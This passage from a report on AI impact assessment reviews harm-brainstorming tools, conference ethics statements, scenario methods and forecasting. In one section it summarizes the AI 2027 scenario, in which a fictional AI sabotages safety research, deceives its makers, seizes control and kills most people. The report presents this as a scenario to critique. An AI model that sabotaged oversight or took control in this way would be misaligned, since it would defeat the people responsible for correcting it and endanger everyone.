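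Designers can list possible harms by considering each use of the system and each group it affects. It helps to write down who is harmed and how. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that contrast a bad entry, "Creates bias in the system", with a good one, "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality". An engineer can tell from the good entry what to test. One harm can also cause another. If the classifier wrongly rejects more applicants from under-represented groups, it also undermines the employer's attempt to hire a more diverse staff.

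The team then ranks the harms, usually by likelihood and severity, and chooses a response to each one it takes seriously. Participants in the study suggested the responses in the first row below, and the others are illustrations.

| Use | People affected | Harm | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site removes posts labeled as toxic | People who post | The site deletes harmless posts | An appeal process and human review |
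| An employer screens applicants | Job applicants | The employer rejects them unfairly | Terms that forbid this use, and tests for uneven error rates |
| Moderators look for abuse | The moderators | Hate groups send them death threats | Keeping moderators' names private |
| A hate group looks for recruits | People the group approaches | The group draws them in | Checks on who gets access |

### Where the procedure breaks

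People often miss harms like the last two in the table, which could occur even if the classifier never made a mistake. Before getting help, most of the 42 participants in Wang and colleagues' main study began with ways the software could fail, such as a wrong summary or insecure data storage. Katzman and colleagues, who place this work in the foresight stage of their four-stage framework, criticize technical researchers in general for the same tendency.

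Teams with a narrow range of expertise make the problem worse. While designing their tool, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered harms while writing instructions for a model, whereas three of the four with that expertise said they did. The sample is tiny and comes from one company, but it suggests that many teams never list possible harms.

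Boyarskaya and colleagues attribute missed harms to "failures of imagination", a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. For example, developers first built general sentiment classifiers to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent. Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that checklists can prevent such failures, because a general checklist tends to ignore differences between technologies and between the people exposed to them.

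Some people probably leave a harm off the list even though they have thought of it, because they have reasons not to write it down. Prompts and examples can help people who are short of ideas, but they do little for people who would rather not look for harms.

### What researchers wrote when a conference asked them

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, in effect ran a large trial by requiring every accepted paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The instructions were brief. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences, and the conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

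Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. The average length was 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. In about 10 percent of the papers, the researchers effectively declined to write one. Researchers were officially allowed to opt out for theory papers, but three-quarters of those papers still included something.

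In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of these statements and counted what they discussed.

| Subject | Statements out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 90 (30%) |
| Bias and fairness | 72 (24%) |
| Robustness and reliability | 64 (21%) |
| Privacy | 58 (19%) |
| The environment | 30 (10%) |
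| Employment and work | 19 (6%) |
| Media, including misinformation | 18 (6%) |
| Who might feel the effects | 193 (64%) |
| Who should act on them | 72 (24%) |

Efficiency, the most common subject, is mainly a technical property, and authors did not always connect it to an effect on society. The figure of 64 percent also makes the authors' work look better than it was, because many named only a field, such as healthcare. The same system can harm patients, nurses and hospital managers in quite different ways.

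Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 statements from papers that appeared online before the conference. Some authors considered only benefits to companies or governments, some assumed that users might have bad intentions but developers would not, and some used the statement as a sales pitch. Others did better, for example by admitting uncertainty or discussing the risks of their own remedies. A sales pitch is weak evidence that its author failed to imagine harms, because the author may have thought of them and left them out. Ashurst and colleagues also point to incentives to play down negative effects.

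Nanayakkara and colleagues infer that most authors wrote the statements toward the end of their research, partly because the conference announced the rule when many projects were well advanced. By then, authors who noticed a harm could change the wording of the paper but would rarely change the experiments.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. In 2021 it introduced a checklist on which authors indicated whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers, and the conference could reject the paper on ethical grounds, but not just for lacking a statement.

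Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of societal impact in 768 of the 2021 papers, or 33 percent, compared with roughly 90 percent under the compulsory rule. In a random sample of 231, 84 (36 percent) discussed positive effects, either alongside or instead of the negative ones the conference had asked about. It was also common to attribute the danger to malicious users, biased data or other people's future work.

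Only 26 of the 231 statements (11 percent) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and 5 (2.2 percent) reported carrying one out. In one of the five, the authors worried about the energy needed to train large models and presented a method that needed far less computing. The method does address the harm, but reducing computation may well have been the paper's original goal.

NeurIPS still uses the checklist. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2026 version among the conference's current requirements, along with ethics flags from reviewers. Authors therefore have to answer questions about harm, but NeurIPS no longer requires all of them to write a separate statement.

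### What researchers do when nobody asks

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or a closely related area. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively, even though 18 had already seen their own work produce such consequences. Ten said they didn't spend enough time considering them, and four said they spent none.

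Their reasons suggest that they lacked both ideas and incentives. Many had no method and wanted guidelines or examples of past problems. One new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it." Others assumed that research with good aims was unlikely to do harm, or that few people would ever use their work. Some relied on the university boards that review human-subjects research, but those boards exist to protect study participants, and the American rules governing them exclude effects on society at large. Academic careers also reward fast progress and publications.

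One researcher told Do and colleagues that when grant applications require impact statements, applicants usually describe their impact positively because they want the money. Another thought that the statements make people consider society while writing rather than while designing studies.

### Software that helps write the list

Several research groups have built software to help list possible harms at the design stage. Most of it uses a language model, a collection of past incidents or both. The best tested is Farsight, by Wang and colleagues, which works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a model. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes three others, AHA!, BLIP and ExploreGen, and presents a new tool.

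| Tool | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA! | A planned deployment of an AI system | A language model imagines how failures could affect different people | Short examples of harm for each group |
| BLIP | Online articles about digital technology | It extracts and summarizes undesirable consequences | A categorized collection to browse |
| ExploreGen | An AI technology | It generates possible uses and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories | A list of uses with risk levels |
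| Farsight | The developer's instructions to a model | It finds similar incidents, and a language model suggests uses, people affected and harms | Warnings, news articles and an editable tree of harms |
| ECHO | A field, such as hiring | People and a language model judge which harms could follow from biased systems | A grid linking biases to harms for each group |
| RiskLens | A description of a product | It ranks past incidents by relevance, and a language model applies them to the product | Five incidents with scenarios, risk scores and suggested responses |

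Farsight finds incidents by converting the developer's instructions and the news reports in the AI Incident Database into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then looking for reports whose numbers are close to those of the instructions. The language model generates intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses, then lists the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. The developer can edit, rate or delete any of these, or add more.

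Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees, about half of them software engineers. Each person first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summarizer without help. They then used one of three tools to list harms from a toxicity classifier, and finally listed harms from an article summarizer without help. Fourteen people used the full version of Farsight, 14 used a lighter version that had the warnings but not the interactive tree, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modeling questions with a published classification of harms.

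After using Farsight, people listed an average of 2.42 more harms on their own than before. The average rose by 3.00 with the lighter version and fell by 0.14 with the guide. Since all three groups had the same amount of practice, practice alone can't explain the difference. While people were using the tools, each version of Farsight yielded about four more harms than the guide. This second comparison is less impressive because the count included harms that the model wrote and participants selected.

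The content of the lists also changed. After using any of the tools, more people started from how someone would use the product rather than how it might fail. The full version had the strongest effect on whether they considered people who never use the product and harms that lead to other harms. One participant reported moving from protecting the company to thinking about users.

RiskLens relies more heavily on past cases. Tang and colleagues collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. For each one, the language model GPT-4o recorded eight features, such as the kind of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The software then estimates how relevant an incident is to a new product:

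relevance = σ(β₁*m*₁ + … + β₈*m*₈ + β_text × *similarity* + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 if they don't. The β values are weights that the software learns, *similarity* measures how alike the two descriptions are, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A medical chatbot could therefore match an incident involving a school chatbot because both use the same technology and have similar users, even if their descriptions share few words.

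In the main test, a language model compared the incidents that RiskLens recommended with those from a generic method, and preferred RiskLens in 86.2 percent of cases. It did so in 85.3 percent of cases for products from the following twenty months, so the method's performance did not depend on the products it was trained on. But RiskLens had learned its weights from 40,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance, so language models supplied both the training ratings and most of the evaluation. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of the judgments against people's, which gives the results some support, but finding relevant incidents does not by itself make a product safer.

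Twenty-one people familiar with AI used RiskLens to assess a product. Judging by their diagrams and spoken explanations, participants considered a broader range of risks afterward and more often used past incidents to justify their views.

*ECHO* starts from the causes of harm, using five kinds of bias that can enter a system between data collection and use. It turns each bias into a short scenario for a particular field and group of people. Deployment bias, for example, arises when people use a system in a setting it was not designed for, such as when software meant to assist a decision makes it alone. Human participants and a language model then judge which harms might follow, such as lost opportunities or stereotyping. The results form a grid with biases as columns, groups of people as rows, and harms in the cells.

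In disease diagnosis and hiring, the method produced different patterns for different biases and settings. These patterns could help a team trace a feared harm back to a decision about data or testing. However, the grids record which harms people find plausible, and people may misjudge how common a harm will be.

### Longer lists and different designs

A longer list is useful only if the team can pick out the harms that deserve attention, and the Farsight study gives some reason to doubt that teams can. Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the study, rated the likelihood and severity of all 989 harms, with three people rating each harm. The average scores did not differ significantly between tools. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that people found more harms of the same quality.

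That reading depends on the ratings, and the raters barely agreed. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The averages were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.14 means they agree 57 percent of the time, though the study used a version that also gives partial credit for near misses. With ratings this noisy, the study might not have detected whether the longer lists were somewhat better or worse.

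The disagreement also affects what a team can do with its list. Suppose a team has 8 possible harms, 2 of them serious, and can deal with only 4. Software extends the list to 12 harms, 3 of them serious. If the team can tell which harms are serious, it deals with 2 from the original list and 3 from the longer one. If its ranking is no better than chance, it deals with an average of 1 serious harm from either list, so the software has only given it more to read.

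Some participants did talk about changing their designs. A few wanted to gather more varied examples of toxic text. One wanted to add instructions against biased output and data leaks, and said they would reconsider whether to continue. But each session lasted at most 90 minutes and used products that the researchers had chosen, so the study could not show whether anyone would follow through. Farsight also did not help people reduce the harms it found. Katzman and colleagues point out that its users wanted such help, and RiskLens now suggests responses.

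The best evidence on what people do afterward comes from peer review rather than software. Nishi and colleagues studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They looked for later public versions of rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. They found 446 and compared each with the original.

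In 217 cases, the authors made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153, they mainly changed how they wrote about it, for example by adding a discussion of limitations. In the remaining 76, or 17 percent, they changed the methods or procedures. Some removed identifying information, some restricted access to data, and others added safety tests or obtained consent.

The true effect of a flag could be larger than 17 percent, since the sample excludes researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag, which may be the biggest change. It could also be smaller, since some of the 76 groups might have made the same changes anyway. Some flags were presumably mistaken, and in those cases leaving the method alone was reasonable. Even so, 83 percent is a large share of research to remain unchanged after a process intended to make research safer.

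Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 cases. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The cause looks more like poor incentives than a lack of imagination, because the reviewer had already supplied the missing idea. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethical questions before researchers collect their data.

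A concern can change the work when the remedy is specific and easy to carry out. In the NeurIPS reviews that Liu and colleagues studied, one reviewer asked a group to stop using an image dataset with known ethical problems. The group agreed to replace it, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. Only 6 of the 96 ethics reviews recommended removing something, while 64 recommended adding material to the paper.

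Experience seems to be more persuasive than a list. In the interviews by Do and colleagues, 13 of the 18 researchers who had seen unintended consequences said the experience had affected later decisions. Some adjusted a project, some consulted experts, and three ended a project or gave up an idea. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of their work. But these changes came after the researchers had built something, and listing harms is supposed to improve on that reactive pattern. In at least one exception, an adviser turned down a student's idea at the start because it could have harmful uses.

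### Harms that a model may leave out

Language models can help developers list more possible harms. Farsight often suggested affected people whom participants had not considered, including those who never use the product. For a mathematics tutor, it suggested that students without the app might feel left behind. Some participants thought this important, while others objected to counting harms to people who don't use the product.

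Yet a list of harms can be broader than an engineer's and still omit harms that the people affected would name. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts and members of the affected groups would ideally have judged the harms, and that they used researchers instead because they lacked time and resources. Their study therefore shows that a model helped employees of a technology company think of more harms, but not how many of the harms that matter to teachers, job applicants or moderators were still missing.

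*ECHO* is more cautious about models, arguing that they cannot capture people's lived experience. It adds that experts may also consider too narrow a range of harms, and that laypeople can point out everyday consequences experts overlook. Its method therefore asks both people and a model to identify possible harms. But the researchers choose the biases, the scenarios and the classification of harms in advance, so a concern that fits none of them could easily be left out.

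The brainstorming tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* has similar limits. It prompts the model for one risk at a time, in under ten words, from one of six categories such as misinformation or malicious use. This keeps the entries specific, but it makes the tool less suited to harms that take several steps to explain, like the one in the veterans' example, where managers cite a chatbot's popularity as a reason to cut counseling.

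RiskLens used GPT-4o and the brainstorming tool used GPT-4.1, both far less capable than the models available in late 2026. A current model could probably produce a more thorough list from the same description. The list would still depend on what the team wrote, and a team that doesn't know how a clinic handles missed appointments can't include that in the description.

A direct test would ask affected people to list harms before seeing the model's list, then count the harms that appear in only one of the two. Tang and colleagues unintentionally came close to this. Their original eight features covered the technology, its setting and its users, but not which vulnerable groups an incident had affected, what safeguards existed or which country's laws applied. The 21 participants noticed such gaps, and their comments led to 13 new features. With these features and revised criteria for judging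 relevance, a language model chose RiskLens over the generic method in 91.4 percent of comparisons. But the participants all knew AI well, and patients or job applicants might have asked for different additions.

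## Writing scenarios of AI in use

A scenario is a worked-out account of one possible future, and planners usually write several to see how a decision would turn out in each. A list of harms might include "managers use the chatbot to justify cuts" without explaining how that would happen. A scenario adds the necessary circumstances: the chatbot becomes popular, the budget shrinks, and the people who could object stay quiet.

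In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the UK's Government Office for Science describes a method that needs at least eight people and takes four or five hours. The group looks for conditions that are both important and highly uncertain, and sorts them under two independent headings. Each heading becomes a line between two opposite outcomes, and crossing the lines gives four futures. Participants describe life in each future and name it, without reserving pleasant names for the futures they prefer. In a later session they test their options in every future and judge each one robust, redundant or in need of modification. The office warns them not to change a future to make a favorite option work.

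### A school district buys a math tutor

Suppose a school district is deciding how to introduce an AI tutor that helps pupils with math homework, and wants to look five years ahead. Some conditions will probably stay the same, such as the state requiring exams that pupils take without software. Others are uncertain. Pupils might use the tutor to learn or just to get answers, and its price might stay low or rise steeply. These two uncertainties are roughly independent, since the first depends on how pupils behave and the second on the software market.

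In the first future, *Workbook*, pupils ask the tutor for hints, and competition drives the price down. Pupils come to class with better questions, and teachers get through the course faster.

In *Rare Book*, pupils learn just as well, but the supplier buys its competitors and triples the fee in the third year. If the district has let its human tutors go, it can't easily drop the supplier, so it pays the fee and cuts other spending.

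In *Answer Book*, the software is cheap and pupils paste in their homework questions. Homework marks rise, so teachers assume the class has understood and move on. The district discovers the problem when exam results arrive in June.

In *Overdue Book*, pupils copy their homework and the supplier raises its price steeply. The district ought to cancel, but homework marks look excellent, so the school board votes to pay. Someone listing harms could include both "pupils stop learning" and "the supplier raises its price" and still miss that copied homework makes the higher price look worthwhile.

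The district can now compare its options.

| Option | Workbook | Rare Book | Answer Book | Overdue Book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace human tutors with the software | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sign for five years at today's price | Needs changes | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Buy one year at a time | Works | Needs changes | Works | Works |
| Test pupils every term without the software | Works | Works | Works | Works |

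The tests are worth having in all four futures, because they cost little and would expose copying months before the exams. Buying one year at a time lets the district leave if the tests go badly. The weakness of buying this way is that the price rises in *Rare Book*, but the district could limit the rise by negotiating a cap on the renewal fee. With the five-year contract, the district would overpay in *Workbook*, where prices fall, and would be committed to a harmful product in the two futures with copying.

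The four futures need not be equally likely, so an option that works in three of them does not necessarily have a 75 percent chance of working. If the district thinks there is an 80 percent chance that pupils will copy and a 50 percent chance that the price will rise, *Workbook* has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Replacing the human tutors works only in that future, so it has a 10 percent chance of working rather than 25 percent.

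### Choosing among hundreds of futures

A national government needs to consider more than two uncertainties. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) uses six: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, what it does to jobs, and how far countries cooperate. For an earlier set in 2023, officials used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. They checked each outcome against every other and discarded combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

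The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with 25 factors and kept nine. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. Ruling out one pair of answers to two questions removes a quarter of these combinations, or 128, so each exclusion needs a good reason.

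Some of the think tank's reasons are debatable. It excluded an escalating AI race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI had already automated much of AI research. But governments could easily spend $10 billion because they fear what a rival might achieve. It also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the set small, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That choice is reasonable for testing safeguards but poor for deciding whether to restrict downloadable models, because it removes the futures in which a restriction would be a mistake.

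Neither organization assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The Government Office for Science also leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

Scenarios of AI go out of date quickly. *The Futures Toolkit* recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty, but the 2026 scenarios look only four years ahead. They replaced a set that was less than three years old.

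### Stories from people who use chatbots

Experts selected all of these futures, whereas *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) asked ordinary Americans to write their own. The study recruited 135 people through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and asked each to write a short story about a personal chatbot and its effects. Each story needed a setting, characters with goals, and a plot that led to a good or bad impact. It had to be at least 1,000 characters long. Participants then explained in at least 50 words why that impact mattered to them. The task took about 45 minutes on average and paid $9.75, with a $2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

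Kieslich and colleagues removed 15 stories that weren't about personal chatbots. Detection software flagged 16 more as probably written by AI, and 14 of those writers withdrew when the researchers contacted them. That left 106 stories. About half (51) were about everyday life, such as scheduling or dating, and 21 were about business. The researchers counted how many stories described each kind of effect, and some described more than one.

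| Effects in the stories | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 (44%) | 5 (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 (38%) | 26 (25%) |

The participants could easily imagine a chatbot helping someone through depression or finding them a better job, but few imagined it improving society. The social harms they described included unemployment, misinformation and the power of large technology companies. Some ideas, such as a falling birth rate as people withdraw into conversations with chatbots, came from only one person. Averaging the responses would hide these ideas, and a panel of engineers might never think of them.

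White participants described undesirable effects more often than other participants did (59 percent versus 44 percent), but Kieslich and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because the sample is small. The instructions also described the limitations of chatbots, including inaccuracy, bias and privacy risks, so the idea for a story about a privacy violation may have come from the researchers. The counts show which effects people find worth writing about, but they are weak evidence of how often those effects will occur.

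### The technological horizon

Most participants imagined a slightly better chatbot in a life much like their own. Their scenarios therefore stay within the technological horizon that Lazar recommends, the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from today's AI and institutions. Writers who imagine a new society as well as a new machine face too many unknowns to say anything useful. If the machine is purely hypothetical, they also have no way to influence its design, short of stopping AI research.

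Lazar advises writers to choose a feature that a plausible system would have within the time horizon, place it among existing institutions, and name the hazards and opportunities it would create, rather than predict the overall outcome. His example is the AI agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. When he wrote in 2025, it was unclear whether agents would stall for years, come to match a competent computer user, or overtake people entirely. Lazar thought one could argue for almost any distribution of probabilities among these futures, and considered it more useful to ask how each would affect society.

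A few large platform companies dominate the economy that agents are entering. An agent extends the reach of whoever controls it, so Lazar expects agents to concentrate more power in those companies. This is a hazard, not a prediction that the platforms will win. Designers can work against it, for instance by building agents that their users control.

The government's scenarios illustrate why he insists on including institutions. AI progress slows in both *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, so knowing how capable the AI is would not be enough to tell them apart. In *Slow Burn*, adoption is limited and security measures contain most harms. In *Open Frontier*, adoption is much wider, many more people lose their jobs, and security measures are less effective.

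Lazar also wants more attention to opportunities. He observes that academic reviewers readily accept speculation about a technology's harms but are more critical of speculation about new uses for it. That bias matters because people will use general-purpose AI only in ways that someone has imagined.

The horizon is difficult to apply to transformative AI, which Lazar defines as AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society and has abilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He suspects it still falls within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems, come from the same companies, and arrive in a society much like the present one. But AI that changes every institution undermines a method that holds institutions fixed. Lazar partly concedes this, and says that holding everything else constant would then be the riskier choice. He would rather explain how today's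 society could turn into the new one than describe the new one alone.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. It has one detailed storyline that splits near the end.

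In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates nearly all of its programming in early 2027, and China steals its model. The AI then improves itself until, about a year later, it far surpasses people at every mental task. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep it safe. A committee of company and government figures votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and by 2030 the AI controls nearly everything and kills almost all people with a biological weapon. In the other they pause long enough to switch to a safer design, which works.

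According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen role-playing exercises informed the story, and hundreds of people reviewed it. Each exercise involves 8 to 14 people, lasts four hours, and starts in April 2027 of the story, because the group considers this the last point "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The exercises then diverge. In some the AI follows human intentions, in some China invades Taiwan, and a few end in a world war, but the published story includes only two of these paths.

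In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to choose the most likely option for the most important points, such as whether the AI shares human goals, but then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalled giving the AI's specific goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

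Lifland also pointed out that a scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if its writer always chooses the most likely event. Suppose that each month there is a 3 percent chance of something extraordinary. A writer who goes month by month will never include such an event, because in any given month it probably won't happen. But the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent.

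The team wrote the second ending partly to show what success might look like and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were. They tried for a while to write a version in which people took much longer to make AI safe, but could not make the politics believable. This may be the most useful lesson of the exercise, since a plan that depends on a long pause would need the political conditions that they could not plausibly describe.

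People can check whether a story this specific turns out to be wrong. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades the story's early predictions, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) grades the story again.

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
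| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| China brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | The group saw no sign of it |

The first grading found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the story's pace. The group averaged across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers less informative. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 percent. The later grading put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent, but by then the group had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in what it measured.

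The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could automate all human work was around 2027, but it had moved later by publication. The median for the narrower milestone of automated programming then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

This grading is more accountability than most scenario writers accept, and the early part of the story has held up fairly well. But the graders made the predictions themselves, and they acknowledge that some of the passages they graded were already true at publication. Describing progress with a single speed also makes sense only if the world is following the same path more slowly, and the missing Chinese project looks more like a different path. Nothing so far tests the most disputed part of the story, in which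 AI deceives its makers and takes control.

### Five steps at 70 percent

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized a style of argument found in speculation about nanotechnology. The writer begins with an "if", describing something that might become possible, and moves on to a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, the writer is treating the possibility as a fact.

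Suppose someone warns that AI agents will drain families' savings. First, agents become able to manage household money. Then banks let them do it, most families sign up, the agents steer customers toward their makers' own products, and regulators fail to notice. Give each step a probability of 0.7, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

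Each of the story's five steps is more likely than not, but the chance that all of them happen is only about one in six. Even if each step had a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole story would be 0.59.

The calculation is correct, but the warning can still be useful. A one-in-six chance of a serious loss can justify a minor precaution, just as a 30 percent chance of rain justifies an umbrella. A harm can also come about in several ways. If four independent stories each had a probability of 0.17 and ended with families losing their savings, the chance of at least one coming true would be about 52 percent. As with the hospital's backups, a precaution that helps in all four, such as a limit on how much money an agent can move in a day, can be worth taking even though each story is unlikely.

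Nordmann's criticism is harder to answer when it concerns readers. Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, because more things have to happen, but can make it feel more probable. In an experiment published in 1983 by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break in relations with the United States would follow. Another group estimated the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, because the invasion supplied a cause that made the break easier to picture.

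Lifland replies that people need specific hypotheses to argue about, even when any one of them is unlikely. This is a good defense of writing scenarios, and the group pays people who find errors or write strong alternatives. But Lifland also said that the team chose a story partly because it makes the subject feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does. That feeling made *AI 2027* persuasive, but it can also mislead readers. Writers can reduce this risk by describing several contrasting futures in equal detail and by giving a rough probability for each important step, although the Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations both chose not to give probabilities.

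### Hype and distraction

Another objection is that stories about powerful AI advertise the companies building it. The historian Lee Vinsel calls one form of this "criti-hype", in which critics accept a seller's claims about a product and merely add that it is dangerous. Lazar's example is warnings that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets. Those warnings relied on what advertising companies said they could do, while research found that targeted ads had modest effects, if any.

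Lazar answers the charge of hype by saying that a conditional claim is not a prediction. This seems too confident, because a company can quote the frightening half of the claim and leave out the "if". Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, also warns that forecasts can become self-fulfilling by influencing decision-makers, and the same may be true of stories. For example, an official who reads that China is about to steal an American model may decide to race harder. The risk is smaller when a scenario also describes what happens if the technology disappoints, as *Slow Burn* does.

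Critics also say that talk of future disasters distracts people from present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public debate about extreme risks, recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because the stories are so vivid, but that it isn't necessarily the greatest risk.

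In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The first and third experiments took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and the United Kingdom. All participants then rated what AI might do.

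As intended, the items about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, they should also have lowered concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation.

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in the third experiment |
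|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Of the six changes, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after that correction. In the third experiment, participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

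This is good evidence that reading about a distant catastrophe doesn't make people care less about present harms, at least straight afterward. But a survey of news readers is weaker evidence about institutions. Nordmann worried that ethical attention is scarce, and critics of AI scenarios often have in mind research grants, newspaper space and legislators' time. A foundation that pays for a study of AI takeover can't spend the same money on an audit of hiring software, even though a person can worry about both. Lazar rightly calls it an empirical question whether work on one problem takes resources from another or attracts more to both. Answering it would require records of what funders and legislatures did.

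## Forecasting AI capabilities and effects with numbers

Planners can use scenarios to test a decision, but they also need to know roughly how soon a capability will arrive and how likely a harm is. A hospital would prepare differently if attackers were likely to have a new AI tool in six months rather than six years. Forecasters make these estimates mainly by extending a measured trend or asking people for probabilities.

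### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the best-known trend in AI, which is the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take more than a working day.

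Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times. To reduce an agent's results to a single number, the researchers fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are the values that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is σ(0), or one half. So *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50 percent time horizon. The value of β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

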